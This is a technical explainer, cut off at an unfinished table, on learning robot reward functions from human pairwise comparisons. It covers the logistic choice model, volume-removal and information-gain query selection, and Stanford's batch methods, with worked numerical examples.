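# Learning robot rewards by choosing questions, and the AI labs' parallel path to RLHF (2017 to 2026)

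## How a reward can be learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot or program improves its score by trial and error. The score comes from a reward function, which takes a stretch of behaviour (the states the robot passed through and the actions it took there) and returns a number. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this number as large as possible. Only this number guides the training, so anything the designer left out of the reward function has no weight.

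Preference-based reward learning is a way to get a reward function without writing one. A person watches two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, the computer adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit the answer, and the process repeats with new examples. Each example is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as a few seconds of driving or arm movement. A short piece of a trajectory is called a segment or clip. The question is called a comparison or query, and the answer is called its label.

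### Hand-written rewards and demonstrations

*Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a car in a racing game that was rewarded for speed. The car drove in a small circle at full throttle because its instructions didn't mention driving straight. A designer can patch that reward, run the car again, and patch the next gap. The Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on the same research, describes this trial and error as normal practice that scales badly, because a more complex robot encounters more kinds of situations and the reward formula has to be right in all of them.

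For some tasks it is hard to write even a first draft of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would mean "scrambled". Even for grasping, which looks simpler, *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier results in which robots did better after a person had physically guided the arm than when they relied on the various formulas engineers have proposed for how stable a grasp is.

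That result suggests showing the robot what to do instead. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them. It can work very well with good demonstrations, but these are rare for robots with many joints. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues had people use a joystick to steer a robot arm around an obstacle to a target. The arm has more joints than the joystick has directions of movement. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, even a user with long experience of controlling robots produced a jerky motion that stopped short of the target. Flaws in the demonstrations carried over into the learned reward. In one case from their study of 15 people, the robot trained on demonstrations kept clear of the obstacle but never went for the target.

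*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives an aggressive driving manoeuvre and the motion of a many-jointed arm as examples of things people find difficult to demonstrate. Even a demonstration that is easy to give may mislead. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student at Stanford, told Stanford News that people in earlier studies wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. A car that learned its reward accurately from such a person's driving would therefore drive more aggressively than that person wants.

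People can often judge a task they cannot do. For example, someone who fails to steer the arm to the target can still see which of two attempts came closer. One could ask that person to mark each attempt out of ten instead, but they would have to apply the same scale from the first trajectory to the fiftieth. Daniel and colleagues report that humans are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, and that earlier experiments had found considerable noise when people rated a robot's actions. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores "in some domains", and just as useful for learning what they preferred. That comparisons are easier is a good working rule, but it may not hold in every domain. Daniel and colleagues themselves chose to collect numerical ratings because a comparison conveys so little information.

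### The logistic choice model

To get from answers to a reward, one needs an assumption about how the answers depend on the reward. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher reward, and do so more reliably the bigger the gap. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A, summed over its steps. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where exp is the exponential function. If the two rewards are equal, the difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2: the person might as well toss a coin. If A is better by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If A is better by 4, exp(−4) is about 0.018 and the probability rises to about 0.98. So out of a hundred such questions the model predicts about 50, 73 and 98 answers in favour of A.

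Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues write it as exp R(A) divided by the sum of exp R(A) and exp R(B), which becomes the formula above when top and bottom are divided by exp R(A). They also compare it to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Here the trajectories are the players, and the person's answer decides which one wins.

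The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes no prediction, and comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot determine where zero lies. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted agreement from 73% to 88%, so the scale of the reward also measures how consistent the person is. The formula underestimates human error when the gap is large. At a gap of 10 it predicts fewer than one wrong answer in 20,000, but real people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

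Learning uses the model in reverse, to infer the reward from the person's answers. Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, equally likely at the start. Under the first, A is better than B by 1, and under the second, B is better by 1. The person picks A. The first candidate gave that answer a probability of 0.73 and the second gave it 0.27, so by Bayes' rule the first candidate now has a probability of 0.73. If the answer to a second question of the same kind also favors the first candidate, its probability rises to 0.88. No single answer is decisive, and later answers can outweigh a wrong one.

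Real problems have a continuous range of candidate rewards rather than two. It is still possible to track a probability for each region of that range. The resulting distribution, called the belief, describes how likely each reward is to be the person's. The alternative is to search for the single reward function that makes the collected answers most probable. Maintaining a full belief takes a lot of computation when the reward has many parameters. Fitting a single reward function scales to large neural networks, but doesn't by itself measure how uncertain the result is.

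### At most one bit

A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, such as the outcomes of a fair coin toss. A two-way comparison has two possible answers, so one answer carries at most one bit. At best, ten answers can single out one candidate reward among 1,024, and twenty can single out one among about a million. But a reward with even a handful of adjustable weights has infinitely many candidates, far more than twenty answers can distinguish.

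In practice, an answer usually gives less than one full bit of information. In the toy case above, where the candidates disagree about the better trajectory by a gap of only 1, the person's inconsistency reduces the average to about 0.16 bits per answer. With a gap of 4, the average is about 0.87 bits. If both candidates favour A by the same gap, the answer gives no information about which one is right, however confidently the person gives it.

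A demonstration shows the human's action at every time step, while a comparison only ranks whole trajectories, as Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Dorsa Sadigh, who led the Stanford work, told Stanford News that preferences carry "at most, one bit of information, but are way more accurate".

Daniel and colleagues thought comparisons gave up too much information. They cited a review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people judging stimuli that vary along a single dimension can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about three to fifteen levels. A rating might then carry as much information as several comparisons, and it can also express that one attempt was far better than another. So they asked for ratings and dealt with the noise by fitting a probabilistic model of the reward. The argument is reasonable, but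 Miller's range applies to simple stimuli, and ratings of a robot's grasp may carry less information after accounting for the noise that Daniel and colleagues report.

Researchers who stayed with comparisons had another remedy, which was to choose the questions carefully. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody gives the computer a set of labelled examples, whereas in active learning the computer picks the most informative examples for a person to label. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes the aim as having the robot learn as much as possible from only a few questions.

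Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explain in *APRIL* what "informative" means in the simplest case. The learner keeps every candidate reward that agrees with the answers so far. Each new comparison divides these into candidates that favour A and candidates that favour B, and the answer eliminates one group. The ideal question divides them in half. If 1,024 candidates remain and the person never errs, an even split is certain to remove 512. If 1,000 favour A and 24 favour B, the answer will most likely be A and remove only 24, and the question yields about a sixth of a bit of information on average. Random pairs are often this lopsided because many include a trajectory that nearly every remaining candidate ranks lower.

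When people answer noisily and the possible rewards form a continuous range, the computer has to calculate which question to ask instead of looking for a clean split. It generates possible queries, scores each with a formula (an acquisition function) that estimates how useful the answer would be, shows the person the highest-scoring one, updates its estimate of the reward and starts again. Each answer can still provide at most one bit of information. Active learning tries to bring each answer closer to that limit, but it requires some computation between questions, and its scores rely on a model of the person.

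### Predecessors, and the two papers of 2017

Most of these parts existed by 2014. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert pairs of short trajectories with a common starting point and kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind. They tried two ways of choosing questions. One drew two policies from the distribution and asked about a situation where they would behave differently; the other chose the question expected to change the distribution most. On four benchmark tasks, active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection, but this was a very favourable test because the "expert" was a program that answered according to the same model the learner assumed. Akrour and colleagues had the learner show one new behaviour at a time, which the expert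 ranked against the best so far, and reached a competent policy with a couple of dozen rankings on two small testbeds. Daniel and colleagues had the learner ask for a rating only when its uncertainty about a reward was large compared with the noise in the person's ratings. Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour's group for their basic approach, Wilson's for their way of eliciting feedback, and Daniel's for the idea of choosing queries by the uncertainty of the reward estimate.

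Two papers then took up the same problem within weeks of each other. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Tom Brown posted theirs to the preprint server arXiv in June 2017. Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, presented theirs in July at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sadigh later moved to Stanford, where the work continued.

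The Berkeley group chose each question by volume removal, which favours the question whose answer should rule out most of the belief. The OpenAI and DeepMind group trained several neural networks on the answers and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, a rougher method known as ensemble disagreement. They collected between several hundred and several thousand answers per task. Both groups said they wanted to be sparing with human effort, but robotics researchers spent the following years refining the individual question, while the labs gathered answers in bulk. The difference may be due to the cost of an answer, or to how much each group could assume about the reward before asking anything. Choosing questions carefully may also stop helping once the reward model is a neural network.

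## The Berkeley method of 2017: asking the question that rules out most

The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues uses the usual active learning loop to update a belief about the person's reward function. The robot constructs both trajectories in each comparison so that the person's answer should rule out as much of that belief as possible. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) built a faster version on the same mathematics in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.

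In their 2017 paper, Sadigh and colleagues argue for letting the robot choose its questions because what it learns about the reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories it meets in training. If the questions come from random stretches of driving, and the road ahead is empty in most of them, the robot may learn how much the person values speed but almost nothing about how much distance to keep from other cars. It then has to guess the first time it meets heavy traffic. A robot that chooses its own questions can deliberately ask about situations with another car in the way.

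Bıyık and Sadigh also point out that collecting and labelling data takes time and money in robotics. The questions can be spread over a crowd when nobody needs a personal result, but learning a reward for one particular person requires that person's own answers. They note that other researchers had chosen queries by the variance of their reward estimates, but that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of queries this method needs.

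Without active learning, the user has to know which examples the robot is missing. In *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a lecture on human-robot interaction, Zhao (2024) lists this as one problem with passive learning. Another is that it can require many highly trained users at scale.

### A reward with a handful of unknowns

A few answers can only settle a few unknowns, so the method restricts what the reward may look like. A designer first chooses the features, which are quantities the robot can measure on any trajectory. The reward is then a weighted sum of them:

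R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding up the products. The robot can compute φ itself, but it has to learn w from the person.

Zhao uses a robot that walks across a grid with a snack and a puddle on it. The reward is a weighted sum of four features: the number of snacks collected (weight 5), the distance from the puddle (2), the distance from the finish (−1) and the number of steps taken (−1). For example, two routes might both reach the finish. Route A collects the snack, passes 1 unit from the puddle and takes 12 steps, so its reward is 5 + 2 − 0 − 12 = −5. Route B skips the snack, stays 3 units from the puddle and takes 8 steps, so its reward is 0 + 6 − 0 − 8 = −2. A person with these weights prefers B because its reward is 3 higher.

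The same gap comes from subtracting the features first. Write ψ for φ(A) − φ(B), which for these routes is (1, −2, 0, 4). Then w·ψ = 5 − 4 − 0 − 4 = −3. In the logistic choice model, the probability of an answer becomes

p(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

where I is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if the person picks B. For the two routes, the model gives A a probability of about 0.05.

The robot learns from a comparison only through ψ, so it learns the same thing from two pairs of trajectories that look nothing alike if their feature differences match. This simplification makes the reward much easier to learn, because a trajectory may consist of hundreds of numbers, but the unknown part of the reward has only one number per feature. But the robot cannot learn about a concern that the designer's features leave out, no matter how many questions it asks.

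### The belief over weights

Doubling all the weights doesn't change which trajectory has the higher reward, so Bıyık and Sadigh limit w to vectors of length 1 or less. These vectors form the unit ball, which is a disc for two features, an ordinary ball for three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more.

Their reason holds exactly only for a person who never errs, because in the logistic model the scale of the reward also reflects how consistently the person answers. Points near the centre of the ball represent people who answer almost at random. The edge of the ball limits how consistent a person can be in the model, and that limit depends on the units the designer chooses for the features.

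At the start the robot has no reason to favour one part of the ball over another. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | I) ∝ p(I | w) p(w)

∝ means "proportional to". The robot multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of the person's answer under that w, then rescales so that the total is 1. Each question defines a plane through the centre of the ball, at right angles to ψ. The weights on one side favour A and those on the other favour B. If the person picks A, the probability falls on the side that favours B, and it falls most at the points farthest from the plane, where that answer was least likely under the model.

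No simple formula describes the belief after several such updates, so the robot keeps a set of sampled weight vectors, with more of them where the belief is denser. It can then average over the belief by averaging over the samples. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples in their experiments. Laying a grid over the ball and storing a probability for every cell would be impractical with many features. At 100 divisions per feature, two features need 10,000 cells and five need 10 billion.

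An algorithm called adaptive Metropolis draws the samples. It starts at some point in the ball and proposes a random step. If the belief is at least as dense at the new point, it takes the step. Otherwise, it takes the step with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. For example, it accepts a step from a point with density 0.5 to one with density 0.2 four times in ten. In the long run, the points it visits are distributed according to the belief. The algorithm uses only ratios of densities, so it never has to calculate the scaling factor in Bayes' rule, which would mean summing over the whole ball. It is "adaptive" because it adjusts the size and direction of the proposed steps to the shape of the samples so far.

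A random walk like this can get stuck on one peak of a distribution and miss the others. Sadigh and colleagues avoid this by using a log-concave belief, which has no separate peaks because the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. A uniform distribution over the ball is log-concave, and it remains so when multiplied by the logistic formula. To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic formula with a rougher one, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), which also keeps the belief log-concave. The new formula gives a factor of 1 to any w that agrees with the answer, however narrowly, and a factor that shrinks exponentially as w disagrees more strongly. A w that scores the two trajectories equally also gets 1, whereas the logistic formula gives it 0.5.

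### Scoring a question by the volume it removes

The robot next needs a way to compare possible questions. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out the part of the ball on the wrong side of the plane, and the best question would produce the even split that Akrour and colleagues describe.

With noisy answers nothing disappears completely, so the method uses a softer notion of volume. Start with a belief whose total is 1 and multiply it by p(I | w) as Bayes' rule requires, but skip the rescaling. The total is now less than 1, and the shortfall counts as the volume removed. It equals E[1 − p(I | w)], where E stands for the average over the belief. The robot computes this shortfall for both answers, takes the smaller, and looks for the query that makes the smaller one as large as possible:

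max over queries of min{ E[1 − p(I | w)], E[1 − p(−I | w)] }

Bıyık and Sadigh describe the inner minimum as protection against the person's answer, because the robot removes at least this much whichever trajectory the person picks.

When a question has two possible answers, their probabilities add up to 1, so the volume that answer A would remove equals the predicted probability of answer B. The score is therefore the probability of the less likely answer. It peaks at 0.5, when the robot assigns both answers equal probability. Scoring questions by the average volume removed instead of the minimum would rank them in the same order. If q is the probability of the less likely answer, the average is 2q(1 − q), which increases with q up to q = 0.5.

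So the robot looks for a question whose answer it cannot predict. The remaining candidate rewards usually disagree on such a question, but the logistic formula also gives each answer a probability of 0.5 when the two trajectories are identical. The Stanford group later addressed this flaw.

### A worked example with four candidates

Zhao teaches the Bayesian update with six candidate weight vectors in place of a continuous ball, and four are enough to follow the whole method by hand. Suppose a car has two features, its speed and the distance it keeps from other cars, both in suitable units. The robot considers four weight vectors equally likely:

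- (1, 0): the person cares only about speed.
- (0, 1): the person cares only about distance.
- (0.71, 0.71): the person values speed and distance equally.
- (0.71, −0.71): the person likes speed and likes to drive close to others.

The robot can ask one of two questions. In the first, ψ = (4, −4), so trajectory A is 4 units faster than B and keeps 4 units less distance. In the second, ψ = (4, 0), so A is 4 units faster and keeps the same distance. For each candidate, the table gives the reward gap w·ψ and the predicted probability that the person picks A.

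| Weights | Gap for (4, −4) | Probability of A | Gap for (4, 0) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.84 | 0.94 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 5.68 | 0.997 | 2.84 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.62 | | 0.84 |

For (4, −4), answer A would remove 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 of the volume and answer B would remove 0.62, so the score is 0.38. For (4, 0), the two amounts are 0.16 and 0.84, so the score is 0.16. The robot asks (4, −4), which makes the person trade speed against distance. The other question offers extra speed with no loss of distance. Three of the four candidates favor the extra speed and the fourth rates both options equally, so the robot can already guess the answer.

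If the person picks A, multiplying each candidate's starting probability of 0.25 by its entry in the table and rescaling gives 0.39 for (1, 0), 0.01 for (0, 1), 0.20 for (0.71, 0.71) and 0.40 for (0.71, −0.71). The robot has nearly ruled out a person who cares only about distance. Under the rougher formula that Bıyık and Sadigh use for sampling, the indifferent candidate (0.71, 0.71) would instead rise to 0.33, the same as the two speed-lovers.

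Asking (4, −4) again would now be of little use. Its score has dropped from 0.38 to 0.12 because the robot expects the same answer. A third query, (0, 4), where A keeps 4 units more distance at the same speed, would have scored 0.38 at first and now scores about 0.415. Its answer would help separate the remaining candidates, since the person who values both features wants the extra distance, the one who likes driving close doesn't, and the one who cares only about speed is indifferent. If the person picks B, (0.71, −0.71) rises to 0.64 and (1, 0) falls to 0.34.

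### Building the two trajectories

The example had a ready list of questions, but a real car has no such list because steering and acceleration can take any value at any moment. The learner has to compose questions from continuous trajectories, in scenes where other people or robots are also moving. Sadigh and colleagues counted this as the new part of their work because earlier learners had not had to do it.

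Their robot synthesises the question by constructing both trajectories from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh define a query by the starting state, the actions of the other agents, and two sequences of actions for the robot's own car, one for A and one for B. Both trajectories begin in the same state and face the same traffic, so any difference between them comes from the car's own actions.

The robot searches over these actions rather than over the car's positions. A function called the dynamics takes the current state and everyone's actions and returns the next state. Applying it step by step turns a sequence of actions into a trajectory, so the car cannot jump sideways or stop instantly, whatever values the search tries. Further constraints can keep the actions within what the car can do. These limits matter because the feature difference that would split the belief best may be one that no pair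 of real trajectories can produce. In that case, the robot has to choose the best question among those that are physically possible.

The search follows the slope of the score. A small change in the steering at one time step alters the later states, which alters the features, then ψ, then the predicted answers, and finally the score. The chain rule of calculus gives the combined effect. The need for slopes also explains why the method averages over 1,000 sampled weight vectors. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that one cannot differentiate through a belief of unknown shape, whereas the average is an ordinary formula that can be differentiated. A quasi-Newton method then uses the slopes at successive points to estimate how the score curves, which lets it take longer and better-aimed steps than it could from the slope alone.

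The search can still miss the highest score, because the score as a function of the actions has many local peaks and a method that only climbs stops at the first one it reaches. Checking every combination is infeasible because, for a clip with 50 time steps and two controls, each trajectory has 100 adjustable numbers and the pair has 200, not counting the starting state and the other cars.

### What the guarantee promises

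The Berkeley method is greedy, meaning that it looks only one question ahead and picks the question with the highest score. This can miss the best series of questions, because a question with a mediocre score might set up an excellent one afterwards. To find the best plan, the robot would have to consider what to ask after every possible run of answers, and the number of runs doubles with each question. Bıyık and Sadigh note that optimal querying is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

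Volume removal has diminishing returns, a property mathematicians call submodularity, which keeps a greedy choice from going far wrong. The more questions the robot has already asked, the less volume any given question can still remove, because a region of the ball can only disappear once. In the example above, the first (4, −4) question with answer A removed 0.38 of the original volume. Asking it again and getting the same answer would remove only another 0.07.

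The standard argument then goes roughly as follows. Suppose the best possible strategy needs k questions to remove a volume V. At any point, the gap is V minus the volume the greedy robot has removed so far. The best strategy's k questions could together close that gap, so at least one of them could close at least 1/k of it. The greedy robot picks the question that removes the most, so it closes at least as much. Each question thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k × ln(1/ε) questions, where ln is the natural logarithm, the gap is at most εV.

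As Bıyık and Sadigh restate the 2017 paper's theorem, the greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions. An adaptive strategy can take earlier answers into account. For ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 2.3, so if the best strategy asks 10 questions, the greedy method removes at least 90% as much volume after about 23.

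This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it bounds the volume removed, while accuracy depends on the volume that remains. A strategy that halved the belief ten times would leave about 0.1% of it. Removing 90% as much would leave about 10%, a hundred times more. Guaranteeing a remainder of about 0.2% takes ε = 0.001 and 69 questions. The greedy robot may do far better in practice, and would also reach 0.1% after ten questions if it found an even split every time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

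The bound also doesn't give an absolute number of questions. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), from Sadigh's ILIAD laboratory at Stanford, raises the questions of how many comparisons a robot needs and whether it can always learn the reward from them. The theorem only compares the greedy robot with the best possible questioner. If the features are so badly chosen that even the best questioner needs hundreds of answers, the greedy robot may need hundreds as well.

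The proof also rests on assumptions that a working robot violates. Bıyık and Sadigh list them for their own theorem, which builds on the 2017 result. The person's answers must follow the logistic model, and the proof ignores errors from simplifying that model, using a finite set of sampled weights, and using an optimiser that may stop at a local peak. The last of these seems the most serious, because the proof requires the robot to find the question that rules out the most, and the search cannot guarantee that. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that looking one question ahead is a sensible policy, while experiments are needed to measure how well the method learns.

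### The driving tests

To measure learning, one needs to know the right answer. In simulation, a program can play the part of the person: it holds a hidden weight vector, w_true, and answers according to it. The experimenter can then check the robot's estimate after every question. The robot's estimate ŵ is the average of w over its belief, and the measure, which Bıyık and Sadigh took over from the 2017 paper, is the alignment between the two:

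m = (w_true·ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The double bars stand for length, so m is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because of the division, m does not depend on the vectors' lengths, which is appropriate because doubling the weights changes no preference.

In the four-candidate example, suppose the person's true weights are (0.71, −0.71). Before any question, the average of the candidates is about (0.61, 0.25) and the alignment is 0.38. After answer A to (4, −4), the average moves to (0.82, −0.13) and the alignment rises to 0.81. After answer B to (0, 4), the alignment reaches 0.96. Zhao instead uses the single most probable candidate as the estimate. That candidate would already be the correct one after the first answer, but its probability would be only 0.40, against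 0.39 for (1, 0). When two candidates are this close, the average is a more cautious estimate.

An estimate can have high alignment and still get a preference backwards. If the true weights are (0.98, 0.2) and the estimate is (0.98, −0.2), the alignment (the cosine between them) is 0.92, but the second weight has the wrong sign. If that feature is distance from other cars, the person wants the car to keep away from them, while the learned reward favors getting closer. Alignment also doesn't measure how well the car drives with the learned reward.

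Sadigh and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulation against approaches that were not active and approaches that did not synthesise their queries. The robot with the full method converged to the desired reward faster than either. The comparison with non-active approaches shows that using the robot's belief to choose questions helps, while the other comparison shows the benefit of constructing questions by searching the continuous space of trajectories. The second result bears most directly on what was new in the paper.

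This is good evidence that choosing questions helps under the paper's assumptions, where a few hand-coded features describe the reward. But it comes from a single domain, and progress per question leaves out the wait between questions. The robot has to run the sampler and the optimiser again before each new pair. Bıyık and Sadigh found this too slow to be practical with a person waiting, and in 2018 they set out to time and shorten it.

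Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study. They could not use the alignment measure there, because nobody knows a real person's true weights, or whether the person's preferences fit a weighted sum at all. The robot learned similar reward functions from different participants. People may agree about how a car should drive, or the features may have been too coarse to capture their differences.

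## How the Stanford group improved the questions, 2018 to 2021

After the 2017 paper, Sadigh's group at Stanford kept the linear reward and the belief over its weights, but changed how the robot finds its questions. The original method made people wait for every question and could produce questions that nobody could answer. It also started with no knowledge of the weights, even though each answer supplies at most one bit of information.

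### Ten questions at a time

Bıyık and Sadigh, of Stanford's ILIAD laboratory, timed the 2017 method on a driving task and found that the robot took 79.2 seconds on average to produce a question. On four other simulated tasks, it took between 96 and 189 seconds.

To fix this, they had the robot prepare questions in batches, ten at a time in the experiments, and update its belief only after all ten were answered. The sampler then runs once per batch instead of after every answer. Several people can also answer different questions from the same batch at once, if nobody needs a personal result.

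Bıyık and Sadigh also replaced the search over steering and acceleration with a list of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. The robot generates the pairs in advance, stores the feature difference ψ of each one, and afterwards only has to score them. Searching would work poorly for a batch, because a small change in the steering barely changes the score, so ten searches might well return ten versions of the same question. However, the list may not include the best question.

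Choosing the best ten from the list is still too hard to do exactly. The value of a batch depends on how much its answers overlap, and there are about 3 × 10⁵⁰ ways to pick ten pairs out of 500,000. So the robot scores each question separately by the entropy of its answer. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable something is and, like the volume-removal score, it peaks when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and Sadigh then compared four rules for turning these scores into a batch:

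- Greedy selection takes the ten questions with the highest scores. These tend to be near-copies of one another.
- Medoid selection takes the top 200, sorts their feature differences into ten clusters and asks the most central question of each cluster.
- Boundary medoid selection plots the feature differences of the top 200 as points, keeps only those on the outer surface of the cloud, and clusters these. The chosen questions end up further apart.
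- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions among the top 200, deletes the one with the more predictable answer, and repeats this until ten remain.

Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the highest-scoring question, so the 2017 paper's volume guarantee still holds. It now requires ten times as many questions, because the proof assumes that the other nine in each batch remove nothing. If the best strategy removes a certain volume with 10 questions, the number guaranteed to remove 90% as much rises from about 23 to about 230. The two medoid rules can discard the top question, so the proof doesn't cover them.

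The measured loss was smaller than that. On an artificial task in which the robot could set the features directly, it learned the most per question when it chose questions one at a time and the least when it chose them at random. The four batch rules fell in between. Greedy selection was significantly worse than the other three. Successive elimination had the best average, but its lead over boundary medoids was not statistically significant. On two of the realistic tasks (landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket), the one-at-a-time method did poorly even when measured per question. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search got stuck at local peaks, which a robot avoids when it picks questions from a list.

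The speed gain was large on every task. The table gives the average time per question in seconds. The other three batch rules were within half a second of successive elimination.

| Task | One at a time | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

If these averages divide a batch's computing time among its ten questions, a person doing the driving task still waits about 55 seconds, but only once every ten questions.

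Bıyık and Sadigh concede that the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the batch methods used the list prepared in advance. They argue that a robot asking one question at a time would still be slow with the same list, since it would have to run the sampler after each answer. That is plausible, but they didn't time it, so it is unclear how much of the fourteenfold speed-up on the driving task comes from batching and how much from the list.

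They then asked 10 people to answer 150 questions on the driving and tossing tasks, using successive elimination to choose the batches. For driving, about 70 answers were enough to learn sensible steering at a fixed speed. Most participants ended up with similar weights, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near-misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. People differed much more on the tossing task, because some aimed for the green basket and some for the red, and the learned weights reflected this after about 100 answers. The study shows that the batch method can learn from real people, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the method learns better than another would.

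### Questions that nobody can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal selects a question that divides this range in half, such as whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would eliminate half the range if the person had perfect judgement, but a real person can't see the difference, so their answer is close to random.

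In the extreme case, a question's two trajectories are identical, and such a question provably gets the highest possible volume-removal score. If A and B are the same trajectory, then ψ = 0, so w·ψ = 0 and the logistic model gives each answer a probability of 1/2 for every weight vector w. Either answer therefore multiplies the belief by 1/2 everywhere, which removes half the volume and gives a score of 0.5.

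No other question can score higher. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the smaller one, which is the score, cannot exceed 0.5. The identical pair is therefore always among the best questions by this measure. Yet the robot learns nothing from it, because rescaling the halved belief gives back the belief it started with.

*Asking Easy Questions* proves this for any number of options K, using the average volume removed. If the robot predicts answer k with probability p_k, that average is 1 − Σp_k². The squares of K numbers that add up to 1 must total at least 1/K, so the average can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and K identical trajectories reach that limit. (The printed proof squares the probabilities for each w and then averages, while the formula that the robot computes averages first. The bound is the same.)

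The flaw is worst at the first question. The starting belief is uniform over the ball, so it gives w and −w equal weight. Under the logistic model, the probabilities of choosing A under w and −w add up to 1, so the average probability is 0.5 for every ψ. Every question therefore ties for the top score, and the robot can't use the score to choose between them.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in the earlier experiments. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the imperfect search. An optimiser that found the true maximum might return two identical trajectories, but one that stops at a local maximum may return a useful question.

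Another possible reason depends on the implementation. The proof requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, so it does not hold for the group's rougher formula, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), under which they can add up to anything between 1 and 2. For an identical pair, that formula gives both answers a "probability" of 1, so neither answer removes anything and the score is 0. In the four-candidate example, the question (4, −4) would score about 0.25 with this formula, while (4, 0) and the identical pair would both score 0. Questions on which the candidates disagree strongly would still score well, and nearly identical pairs would score badly.

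So the theorem shows a flaw in volume removal under the logistic model, but that flaw may not have affected the robots that Stanford had already built. Bıyık and Sadigh introduce the rougher formula only to speed up the sampling. Palan and colleagues give it just before the volume-removal objective and use the same symbol in both, so they may have used it to score the questions too. *Asking Easy Questions* uses the logistic model in all its experiments, and volume removal gave its participants several questions whose options they could not tell apart. Its results are good evidence against that version of volume removal, but the improvement over the older robots may have been smaller.

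### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces the volume-removal score with information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its belief. Calculating the entropy of a belief over a continuous ball is awkward. But the information that an answer carries about w is equal to the information that w carries about the answer, so one can work with the answers instead:

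information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, and E is the average over the belief. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain.

H(answer) measures the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. For each sampled w, the robot calculates how uncertain a person with that w would be about the answer, then subtracts the average of these values from H(answer). A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the person could easily give it.

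For the identical pair, the robot's uncertainty and the person's are both 1 bit, so the information gain is 0. For (4, −4) in the four-candidate example, the average probability of answer A is 0.62, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. Two of the candidates would pick one side with probability 0.98 (0.13 bits each), one is indifferent (1 bit) and one is almost certain (0.03 bits). These four values average 0.32 bits, so the information gain is about 0.63 bits. The table shows all the questions from the example before the robot has had any answer, with each column rounded separately.

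| Question | Volume-removal score | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
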